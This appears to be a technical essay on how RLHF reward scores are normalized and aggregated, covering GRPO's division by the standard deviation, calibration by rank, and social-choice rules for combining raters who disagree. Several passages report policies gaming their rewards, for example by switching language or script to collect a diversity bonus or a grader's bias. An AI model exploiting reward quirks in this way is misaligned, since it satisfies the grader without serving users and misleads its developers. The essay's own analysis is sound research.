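The earlier study of AI evaluators in 23 languages found higher scores for languages with less training data, but it translated both the prompt and the response. A policy that always answers in the prompt's language can't exploit this offset. A policy that can switch languages might, just as one could earn a higher score by answering a request for a poem with a tech article.

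In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a model for English and eight Indian languages. When the sampled answers to a prompt used different scripts, those in the Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. Most of this gap came from two kinds of task, producing structured data and using workplace tools, where English field names and commands can satisfy the grader.

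The script itself may not have caused the difference in reward, because the answers also differed in correctness, length and formatting. But the difference would still have pushed the policy towards the Latin script. After training, the model scored 19 points lower on a test of finding answers in Indian-language passages and 12 points higher on the English version. Raj and colleagues offer the lack of rewards for answering in Indian languages only as a possible explanation.

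Correcting the reward can go too far. When the researchers trained only on data in Indian languages and rewarded only those languages, the model began to answer English prompts in Indian scripts. To prevent this, they kept 9.9% English prompts in the final training mixture. They also raised each answer's score by 0.3 times the share of its words in the requested script. Accuracy improved on a translated instruction-following test, but the share of output in the requested script fell from 95.1% to 84.6%. Rewarding the requested script therefore didn't reliably produce it, perhaps because other parts of the reward worked against it.

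A policy can also exploit an unintended reward offset between languages. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, rewarded responses for four-word sequences that no other response to the same prompt contained. On mathematics problems, the policy often earned this reward by writing in a different language or by adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% without the diversity reward.

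Even a program that checks mathematical answers can score correct answers lower in some languages than in others. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, measured how often a checker that required an exact match rejected correct answers. It rejected 64% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers in Japanese, 12% in English and 7% in Chinese. Nearly all the rejected Japanese answers had angle brackets around the number, as in <18>. A smaller model from the same family had its highest rejection rate in English, because it added other formatting there.

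If only some answers to a Japanese prompt have brackets, the policy can get a higher reward by dropping them, which does no harm. But if every answer has them, all get zero, whether correct or not, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The simplest remedy is for the checker to compare numerical values instead of exact text, which would have accepted about 95% of the wrongly rejected Japanese answers.

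### What GRPO's normalization removes

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, corrects each prompt's scores automatically. It samples a group of responses to a prompt and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (score − group's mean score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

A response with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. This is the z-score from translation research, applied to a prompt instead of a rater. The subtraction removes the prompt's offset and the division its scale factor:

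| Prompt | Scores | After subtracting the mean | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question | 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Poem | 10, 20, 30 | −10, 0, 10 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Greeting | 2.99, 3.00, 3.01 | −0.01, 0, 0.01 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

If the poems differ in quality only as much as the tax answers do, GRPO has corrected an error. But it also rescales the greetings to the same spread, although their scores are almost identical. We can't tell from the scores whether the greetings are equally good or their scores just have a small scale factor.

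When the group has only two responses, their advantages are always 1 and −1 unless they tie. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the advantages therefore depend only on which response scored higher, not on by how much.

Offsets that differ between responses to the same prompt also remain, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify them. If four English answers score 3.0 and four equally good Hindi answers score 3.1, the English answers all get an advantage of −1 and the Hindi answers all get 1, although the reward model's bias was only 0.1 points.

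Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effect of the KL penalty. If the penalty is outside the normalization, dividing a prompt's scores by a standard deviation s has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying that prompt's penalty by s. A prompt whose scores are close together therefore gets a weak penalty, so the policy can change a lot for a small improvement. If the developer subtracts the penalty from the score before normalizing, the division rescales both, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains. The division then preserves the balance between reward and penalty on each prompt but still changes the size of the update. In both cases, the standard deviation changes as the policy learns, so these descriptions hold only for one moment in training.

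### The hidden weight on easy and hard prompts

The effect of the division is clearest when a program marks each response right (1) or wrong (0). If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the average update follows the slope of p, so training maximizes the average success rate. Davis and Recht show that with the division, in a large group, it follows

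slope of p / √(p(1 − p)) = slope of 2 × arcsin(√p)

because the derivative of 2 × arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1 / √(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore maximizes the average of this arcsine function instead of the average success rate. Improving by one percentage point on a prompt with a success rate of 5% or 95% counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on a prompt with a rate of 50%.

If the checker is accurate, a mark of 1 already means "correct" for every prompt. The division then has no difference in scale to remove, and only changes how much weight each prompt gets.

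*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates the size of this change from one language model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. Problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. These figures assume a very large number of responses per prompt. In a simulation with eight responses per prompt, the shares were 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

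The change is smaller in small groups because in many of them the answers are all right or all wrong, which makes every advantage zero. For a group of eight, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which averages 44% for these problems. Some developers discard such groups and sample more prompts, which also changes the mixture of prompts the policy learns from.

In the simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so the result doesn't show what happens when learning one prompt interferes with learning another. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine function to the plain success rate. A model that could answer every prompt correctly would maximize both, so the choice matters only when the model can't learn everything or training stops early.

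### Whether to keep the division

Noise in reward model scores is a reason not to divide the scores on each prompt by their standard deviation. Li and colleagues model each score as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on two prompts, while true quality has a standard deviation of 2 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Quality accounts for 94% of the variance in scores on the first prompt but only 4% on the second. After the division, both sets of scores have the same variance, so the second prompt affects the policy as much as the first, even though its scores vary almost entirely because of noise.

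They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 prompts from real conversations with a reward model's scores:

| Measure | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on a general test, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Win rate on creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Average number of distinct responses to one prompt | 2.08 | 2.28 |

On mathematics problems marked right or wrong, the division made little difference. This fits the noise explanation, since those marks had almost no noise. But dropping the division also changes the overall size of the updates and their balance with the KL penalty, which may explain part of the gain. The experiment didn't measure whether scale factors differed between prompts. If they differed a lot, the division would have removed a real problem along with the useful information about which prompts had clear winners.

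In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue for continuing to divide by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. Using a simplified model in which answers are marked right or wrong, they prove that the slope of a prompt's success rate can change faster when its rewards vary more. A large step is then more likely to overshoot. Dividing by the standard deviation makes steps smaller on those prompts and larger on the rest.

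They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Partway through training, the version with the division led the version without it by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. It also did better than a version that divided every prompt's scores by one standard deviation for the whole batch, so the gain didn't come only from larger updates overall. With a model of 7 billion parameters that could already solve most of its training problems, the three versions finished too close to tell apart.

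The two papers' results differ somewhat on mathematics, where Li and colleagues found little effect. This may be because of the models or the problems used. Neither paper shows that the division helps with a reward model's scores, which are most likely to differ in scale between prompts.

A compromise is to set a minimum for the divisor. Raj and colleagues used 0.05 when training for Indian languages, so that almost identical rewards wouldn't turn into large advantages. The minimum applied to 44% of groups on the instruction-following task they had added. This minimum works well if 0.05 is a trivial difference on every prompt. If one prompt's scores have a scale factor a tenth as large as the others', the minimum will suppress real differences there.

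Filtering prompts by how much their scores vary relies on the same assumption. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found that when a prompt's scores barely differ, the updates come mostly from the penalty terms rather than the task. Keeping only the prompts with the most variable rewards improved performance on planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. But doubling a prompt's scores quadruples their variance, so a developer who used this filter with a reward model could keep a prompt because its scores were on a larger scale, even if its responses were all about equally good.

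### Reducing the reward for responses that are already good

Wang and colleagues (2024) addressed another weakness of the KL-regularized optimum. If one response beats a good reference response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, their Bradley-Terry scores differ by 2.3. With a β of 1, the best policy therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the second by 10. Few people would notice the improvement, and a reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

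Their log-sigmoid transform replaces the score with

new score = log σ(score − reference score for the prompt)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(score − reference score) is the probability that the response beats the reference, so the new score is the logarithm of that probability. With this score, the odds in the example rise by only 1%. A one-point increase in the old score adds almost a full point to the new one when the response is far below the reference, but only 0.03 when the response goes from 3 to 4 points above it.

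The reference score has to be specific to the prompt. Without a reference score, the transform would turn the tax answers' scores of 1 and 2 into −0.31 and −0.13, a gap of 0.19. It would turn the poems' scores of 4 and 5 into −0.018 and −0.007, a gap of 0.011. A harmless difference in offsets would become a difference in scale, and the policy would learn far less from the poems. Any nonlinear transform has this problem. Subtracting a reference score for the same prompt before applying the transform prevents it, because an offset raises the reference score as much as the responses' scores.

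For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt to estimate the score that 85% of responses fall below. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". They trained small models from Google's PaLM 2 family and compared policies that had moved equally far from the reference policy. Those trained on transformed scores won more often, according to both a larger reward model and a separate AI judge. Their responses also made less use of features the reward model scored highly, such as lists.

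Using the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than using raw scores. Arbitrary offsets could explain this, but zero could also have been a bad cutoff for most prompts.

The transform also changes how scores for different criteria combine. Suppose one response beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and another beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum, because the second response's very high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. The sum of the transformed scores favors the first response, which is 1.8 times as likely to beat the references on both criteria (0.9 × 0.9 against 0.45 × 0.99) if the two judgments are independent.

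The reference score removes a prompt's offset but not its scale factor. It also removes any real difference in answer quality between prompts. If nearly all of the model's answers to a difficult legal question are wrong, the answer at the 85th percentile may also be wrong, and the transform will treat it as good enough.

### Replacing scores with ranks

Balashankar and colleagues go further and keep only the order of the scores. Their calibrated score for a response is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it beats, counting ties as half. They estimate this share by sampling 100 responses per prompt. This gives at least a 95% chance that the estimates for all possible responses to a given prompt are within 14 percentage points of the true shares.

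Like any ranking, this removes every distortion that preserves the order, along with the size of the gaps. The table compares it with the other methods on two sets of scores. The log-sigmoid uses a reference score of 2, and the ranks compare each response with the three in its own set:

| Method | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 | Scores of 1, 2 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | −1, 0, 1 | −4, −3, 7 |
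| GRPO | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −0.81, −0.60, 1.41 |
| Log-sigmoid | −1.31, −0.69, −0.31 | −1.31, −0.69, 0.00 |
| Rank | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 |

Using ranks limits the damage if the 12 is a mistake by the reward model, but discards useful information if the response really is outstanding. GRPO keeps the outlier's lead but reduces the gap between the other two responses from 1.22 to 0.20.

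Ranks also limit how far a policy can exploit an offset tied to the response. If answers in Hindi got a bonus of 10 points, training on raw scores with a β of 0.5 would multiply their odds by e²⁰, or almost 500 million. Calibrated scores can differ by at most 1, so the bias would still favor Hindi but could raise the odds by at most a factor of e², or 7.4.

When no two responses tie, the reference policy's calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so the best policy moves equally far from the reference policy on each one. With a β of 0.5, its responses would beat the reference policy's 66% of the time, according to the reward model, on the greetings as well as the tax answers. Calibration therefore has the same problem as GRPO with prompts where the responses hardly differ.

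*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the even spread of quantile rewards to make the constant Z in the formula for the best policy equal to β × (e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. This simplifies training because a developer can calculate the right change in probability for a single response without comparing it to another.

As evidence that calibration is necessary, Balashankar and colleagues plotted the scores of 100 responses against their ranks for each of ten prompts. The relationship was rarely a straight line, and its shape varied from prompt to prompt. They call this miscalibration, but a good reward model can also produce uneven scores. If 90 answers to a question are correct and ten are nonsense, the scores should form two clusters. Converting these scores to ranks would spread the 90 correct answers over most of the scale.

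In experiments with a PaLM 2 model, training on calibrated scores gave higher win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness than the alternatives did at the same distance from the reference policy. For summaries, it roughly matched the best alternatives. Adding a transform for models that use best-of-n sampling raised win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries. All these win rates come from a larger reward model, which agreed with human choices only about 77% of the time.

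GRPO and calibrated scores achieved similar win rates in a separate comparison. This suggests much of the benefit may come from putting each prompt's scores on a common scale, and less from the particular method.

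## Adding up the scores of people who disagree

Developers usually train a single policy for everyone, so they have to decide how much each person's scores count when people want different things. Correcting for severity doesn't settle this. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena value two responses as follows:

| Person | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 |
| Omar | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lena | 0 | 0.4 |
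| Sum | 1 | 0.8 |

A has the higher sum. If the developer first rescales each person's values to run from 0 to 1, B has the higher sum, by 2 to 1. The right choice seems to depend on whether Ruth gains more from A than Omar and Lena together gain from B. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility, where utility is how much a person values an outcome.

### Which comparisons each rule needs

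In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of building a group's ranking from their individual rankings alone can meet all four of these conditions: it works for any set of rankings, it follows unanimous preferences, its order for two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person always gets their way.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't help if everyone's scale has its own unknown offset and scale factor. We might know that Ruth's preference for A over B is twice as strong as her preference for B over C, but we still couldn't compare the strength of either with that of Omar's preferences.

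Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers worked out in 1977 which rules for ranking options fit different kinds of comparison between people's utilities. If everyone's utilities have the same unit but their offsets may differ, ranking options by the sum of utilities is the only method that meets Arrow's first three conditions and treats everyone alike. If only levels are comparable, we can say who is worse off but not by how much. Similar conditions, together with a mild requirement of equality, then lead to a rule that ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is and breaks ties by the next worst-off.

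These theorems assume that utilities can be compared between people. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask what could justify such comparisons. In their simplest example, everyone's utility rises by 1 with each extra unit of some good, whatever else they have. If the good is money, a utility gap of 2 between two responses means the better one is worth two dollars more to that person. Dollars are then a common unit, and a planner who relies on it and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions must add up the utilities.

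Caradonna and Raines don't claim that a common unit measures how people feel. A dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so adding up dollar values gives rich users more influence. Other units can produce a different winner, and choosing a unit takes an ethical or economic argument.

### What each normalization claims

Range normalization stretches each person's values to run from 0 to 1. It rests on the ethical assumption that the difference between the best and worst response matters equally for everyone. In our example, Omar's preference then counts as much as Ruth's. This is a useful correction if Omar said 0.4 because he avoids high numbers, but it discards a real difference if he cares less than Ruth does.

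The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. Suppose we add a response C, which Ruth values at 0 and the others at −0.6. After range normalization, the values are:

| Person | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Lena | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.2 | 2 | 0 |

C comes last, but including it makes A win instead of B. This breaks Arrow's third condition, since nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

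Variance normalization divides each person's values by their standard deviation, as the z-scores in translation research do. It rests on the claim that everyone's preferences should vary by the same amount over the whole set of responses. Suppose that, of four responses, Ruth values A at 1 and the rest at 0, while Omar values B and C at 1 and the rest at 0. Range normalization leaves A, B and C tied. Variance normalization raises Ruth's value for A to 2.3 and Omar's values for B and C to 2.0, so A wins. People who care about something rare among the responses therefore get more weight on it.

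If each person gets one vote, B wins the original example by two votes to one, and would still win if Ruth valued A at 100. This rule rests on the view that everyone should have an equal say in each decision, however much they stand to gain or lose.

Caradonna and Raines show that several well-known rules are sums of utilities in different units. One, defended by the economist John Harsanyi, adds up the utilities inferred from people's choices between gambles. Another is the range-normalized sum. A third, Nash welfare, multiplies people's utilities, which ranks options the same way as adding up their logarithms. If people's preferences vary enough, every sum in a common unit is one of these three or a simple combination of them.

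### What one reward model learns from everyone's choices

Developers who train a reward model on choices pooled from many people rarely choose a normalization, but the training method still determines how much each person counts. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its average probability of winning against the other responses.

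Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Assume unlimited data and a separate score for each response. At the best fit, a small change in response y's score no longer reduces the loss, which requires

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over other responses z = average share of people who prefer y to z

The right side is y's Borda count. The left side rises with y's score, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

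The Borda count depends on how consistently people choose as well as on what they value. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena all have the same decisiveness factor k, which multiplies the utility gap in the Bradley-Terry formula:

| Decisiveness | Ruth chooses A | Omar and Lena each choose A | Average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 73% | 40% | 51% | A |
| k = 5 | 99% | 12% | 41% | B |

With a low k, the result matches the raw sum, because the sigmoid is nearly straight for small gaps. As k increases, everyone's choice becomes almost certain and the result approaches a majority vote. The two methods also agree if everyone has the same utilities.

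Where they disagree, the Borda count tends to favor compromises. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones:

| Users | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second third | 4 | 1 | 0 |
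| Last third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but get the highest reward score, because they win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative. Their score is only about 0.013 points higher, so a policy trained with a normal KL penalty would hardly favor them. But it would also miss the larger benefit of writing short or long summaries.

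The winner can also depend on which responses the developer samples. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally common types of user disagree about two responses. Raising a third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% changes which of the first two responses scores higher, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of a response can have a similar effect. This matters in practice because language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

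Some developers first reduce several raters' choices to the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks responses by how many other responses each one beats in a majority vote.

Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, which can cause a further failure. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features can rank B above A even if every rater prefers A. The weights that best fit the other comparisons may get this one wrong. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that such a model ranks responses consistently with unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the distance between the two responses is the same in every pair. Developers can equalize the distances by adjusting the loss, but they may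 need new data to cover the directions evenly.

### Why more choices don't reveal the average

Suppose a third of users prefer A to B by 3.2 points and the rest prefer B by 1 point. With a k of 1, A wins 50% of comparisons, although its average utility is 0.4 points higher. If the preferences were reversed, A would still win 50% of comparisons, but B would have the higher average. The win rate alone therefore can't show which response has the higher average utility. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about who made which choice, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility.

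Siththaranjan and colleagues show that regression would recover the average utility if people reported their utilities directly. But ratings can be used as utilities only if different people's ratings are comparable.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains that, under some simplifying assumptions, a pooled model learns a weighted average of users' preferences in which the people with the strongest preferences count least. A user's weight is the average of p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the user picks the first response in a pair. Someone who splits 50-50 on a pair has a weight of 0.25 on it, and someone who chooses one response 99% of the time has a weight of about 0.01.

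Their remedy is to train the reward model only to put the two responses in the order that most people choose, without matching the size of the majority. This recovers the ranking by average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes a response more than average, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. These differences then cancel, so two responses with equal averages each win half the time, and a response with a higher average than the other wins more than half.

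The symmetry assumption excludes many of the worrying cases. In one of Aouad and colleagues' examples, 70% of users slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. If those preferences are worth 1 and 10 points of utility, the first option wins 51% of comparisons, although its average utility is 2.3 points lower. The sign estimator also ranks the majority's choice higher, so it would make the same mistake as ordinary training on this pair.

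The sign estimator did better in a simulation with 200 artificial users based on survey answers from real people. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each user would be to prefer one response to another in 43,834 pairs. Aouad and colleagues used these probabilities to express each user's preferences as a list of feature weights, then compared the average list with the one each method learned. An angle of 0° between the two lists would be a perfect match, and 90° would mean no relationship. The sign estimator reduced the angle from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked differently from the average user fell from about 12% to 8%. These users' preferences were not exactly symmetric, so the method can work with some asymmetry.

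However, the "true" utilities in this test come from choice probabilities, assuming that every user has the same k. If Omar chooses more consistently than Ruth because he reads more carefully, the method treats him as having stronger preferences. Their utilities share a unit only because the method assumes equal noise, and their choices can't confirm that assumption.

### How much average utility a method can lose

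If no method can always find the best response, we can ask how badly each one might do. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines distortion as the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by what the trained policy achieves in the worst case. The paper assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same k.

Suppose k is 5, and 1% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 99% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.004. Choices between any two responses then split evenly, so if each user makes only one choice, no method can distinguish A from the rest. But A's average utility is 0.01, about 2.5 times that of any other response. Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has some case this bad. For large k, the unavoidable distortion is about k / 2.

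Ordinary reward modeling can do worse. Even with no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point, the distortion grows at least in proportion to k, though it can't exceed 6.4 when k is 5. With a limit, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k. This can happen when most comparisons involve a response that the policy can hardly ever produce. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but may misrank the responses that the policy can produce.

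Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by not using scores. It looks for a policy whose responses people would prefer at least half the time over those of any other allowed policy. When each user makes one choice, no method can guarantee a lower worst-case distortion.

These guarantees depend on a normalization too. Limiting everyone's utilities to between 0 and 1 caps how much any one person can gain or lose. The ratio also needs a meaningful zero. If we added 1 to all the utilities in the example, A's advantage would shrink from a factor of 2.5 to 1.006, even though the differences between responses would stay the same. The results are useful for comparing methods under the same assumptions, but a developer can't use them to measure how much real users lose.

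### Giving each person or group a reward model

Another approach is to keep people's preferences separate. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) built a reward model that summarizes a few of a user's choices as a list of numbers and uses that summary to score new responses for that user.

They tested it on artificial users who judged responses by different criteria, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two users, a version based on GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary reward model. With four users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The ordinary model had little chance of doing well, because the researchers had mostly kept pairs on which the users disagreed.

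The method's scores had very different scales for different users, which made it harder to train a policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues give the example of one reward function that scores two options 100 and 50 and another that scores them 50 and 0. These differ only in offset, since the gap is 50 in both. Scales can also differ, because the size of the gap for a user who always makes the same choice depends partly on when training stops.

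Their solution replaces each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to others. This puts every user's scores between 0 and 1, and it improved policies in simulated robot tasks. But averaging these probabilities over users gives the Borda count again, so the new scale doesn't solve the problem of comparing utilities. Once trained, a policy that adapts to each user only needs to compare responses by that user's own preferences. But during training, users share the policy's parameters, so those with larger score gaps can still have more influence.

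A developer who has a reward model for each person or group can also combine the scores to train one policy for everyone. The rules for doing so need different information:

| Rule | Comparison it assumes | Can pairwise choices support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A common unit | Only if everyone's choices are equally noisy |
| Highest score for the worst-off group | Common levels | No, because each group's offset is free |
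| Highest product of utilities | A meaningful zero for each person | No, because choices between responses don't reveal a zero |
| No group can gain without another losing | None | Yes, but many policies may qualify |

Max-min training uses the second rule. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 that sorts users into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group and trains the policy to raise the lowest group's score. Here are two equally good fits for group 2:

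| Reward model | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Group 2, first fit | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2, second fit | 3 | 4 |

With the first fit, the lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so max-min training favors B. With the second, they are 3 for A and 1 for B, so it favors A. We can't tell from Group 2's choices which fit is right.

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's scores, possibly with a constant added, gives the same ranking for every set of scores consistent with the choices. This rules out max-min and the product. Shirali and colleagues favor equal weights because they think unequal ones need a strong justification. But equal weights on these scores mean equal weights on utility only if everyone has the same k.

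Subtracting each group's score for a default response, such as the one the original model would have given, removes the free offset. Max-min training then favors the group that gains least over the default. That may be a reasonable aim, but a group that gains little could already be better off than the others.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, offer a range of rules between these extremes:

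combined score = (1 / α) × log(average of exp(α × each person's score))

As α approaches 0, this becomes the average. Very negative values of α bring it close to the lowest score, and very positive ones bring it close to the highest. In our original example, the average favors A, but an α of −1 gives A 0.24 and B 0.25, so B wins. If we subtract 1 from both of Ruth's scores, which leaves all her predicted choices the same, A wins again, with 0 to B's −0.30. Any α other than 0 therefore needs comparable levels as well as a common unit.

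*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) uses the last rule in the table of comparisons and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without harming another. This avoids comparing groups, but in our example it accepts both A and B, so someone still has to choose between them.

Better data can solve part of the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that one choice per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but that two choices per person can, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for collecting preferences among three responses instead of two. But even thousands of choices by Ruth and Omar would only measure each person's preferences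 relative to the noise in their own choices, so they wouldn't show whether a gap of 1 matters equally to both.

### Does voting avoid the problem?

Voting methods such as Nash learning use only people's choices, so they don't require anyone to compare utilities between people. They can also handle cycles, in which most people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, by choosing each response some of the time. But votes don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another, and a developer who wants to benefit users still has to decide whether that should count.

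Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer not to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, as a majority vote would. The majority gains a little, while some low-income students miss information they need to afford college.

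Voting is easier to defend if the aim is a legitimate decision. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: applying the developer's own standards to new cases, providing evidence about facts or public opinion, and deciding on the public's behalf. In the first role, disagreement is mostly noise, and the developer can overrule the raters. In the last, majority rule is a natural starting point, but the raters must be representative of the public, and the developer must accept decisions it dislikes.

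Coyne recommends separating the questions that raters answer and deciding how to treat the answers to each. A developer could then treat ratings of medical accuracy as measurements, correcting them for how harshly each rater scores, and treat judgments about political humor as votes. Combining both in one helpfulness score would make it hard to do either properly.

### Is normalization a fair convention?

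If nobody can say whether Ruth or Omar cares more, giving them equal influence seems a reasonable compromise. It also stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating all their ratings. But "equal influence" can be defined in several ways. In the examples above, range and variance normalization produced different winners, and adding an unpopular response changed the range-normalized result.

A developer can test whether the choice of normalization matters by ranking responses under several normalizations and with different sets of responses. If the same response always ranks first, the developer doesn't need to settle the ethical question behind that choice. Otherwise, the developer should say which normalization it chose and why. Calibration responses could give people's ratings a common unit, but two people who use the scale identically may still differ in how much a one-point improvement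 matters to their lives.

### Does personalization make aggregation unnecessary?

For some requests, a chatbot can give each person what they want without anyone having to compare their utilities. For example, it can give Ruth the short answers she likes and Omar the long ones he likes. This also avoids the compromise in the summary example, where the pooled model favored medium-length answers that few people wanted.

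But developers have little information about a new user, so they still have to choose a chatbot's default behavior. Giving everyone a separate model may also be too expensive. Park and colleagues suggest sorting users into a smaller number of groups, which requires weighing the preferences of people within each group.

Some decisions also affect people other than the user. If Omar wants help writing an insulting message about Ruth, a model personalized to Omar would reflect his preferences but not hers. Shirali and colleagues note that developers may want a single policy when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

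Even with a single user, a developer has to decide how much each prompt counts. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) treat each prompt-response pair as a separate option and assume that people can compare all of them. If Ruth's chatbot could become either slightly better at poems or much better at tax questions, the developer would need scores that are comparable across her own prompts to choose between these improvements.
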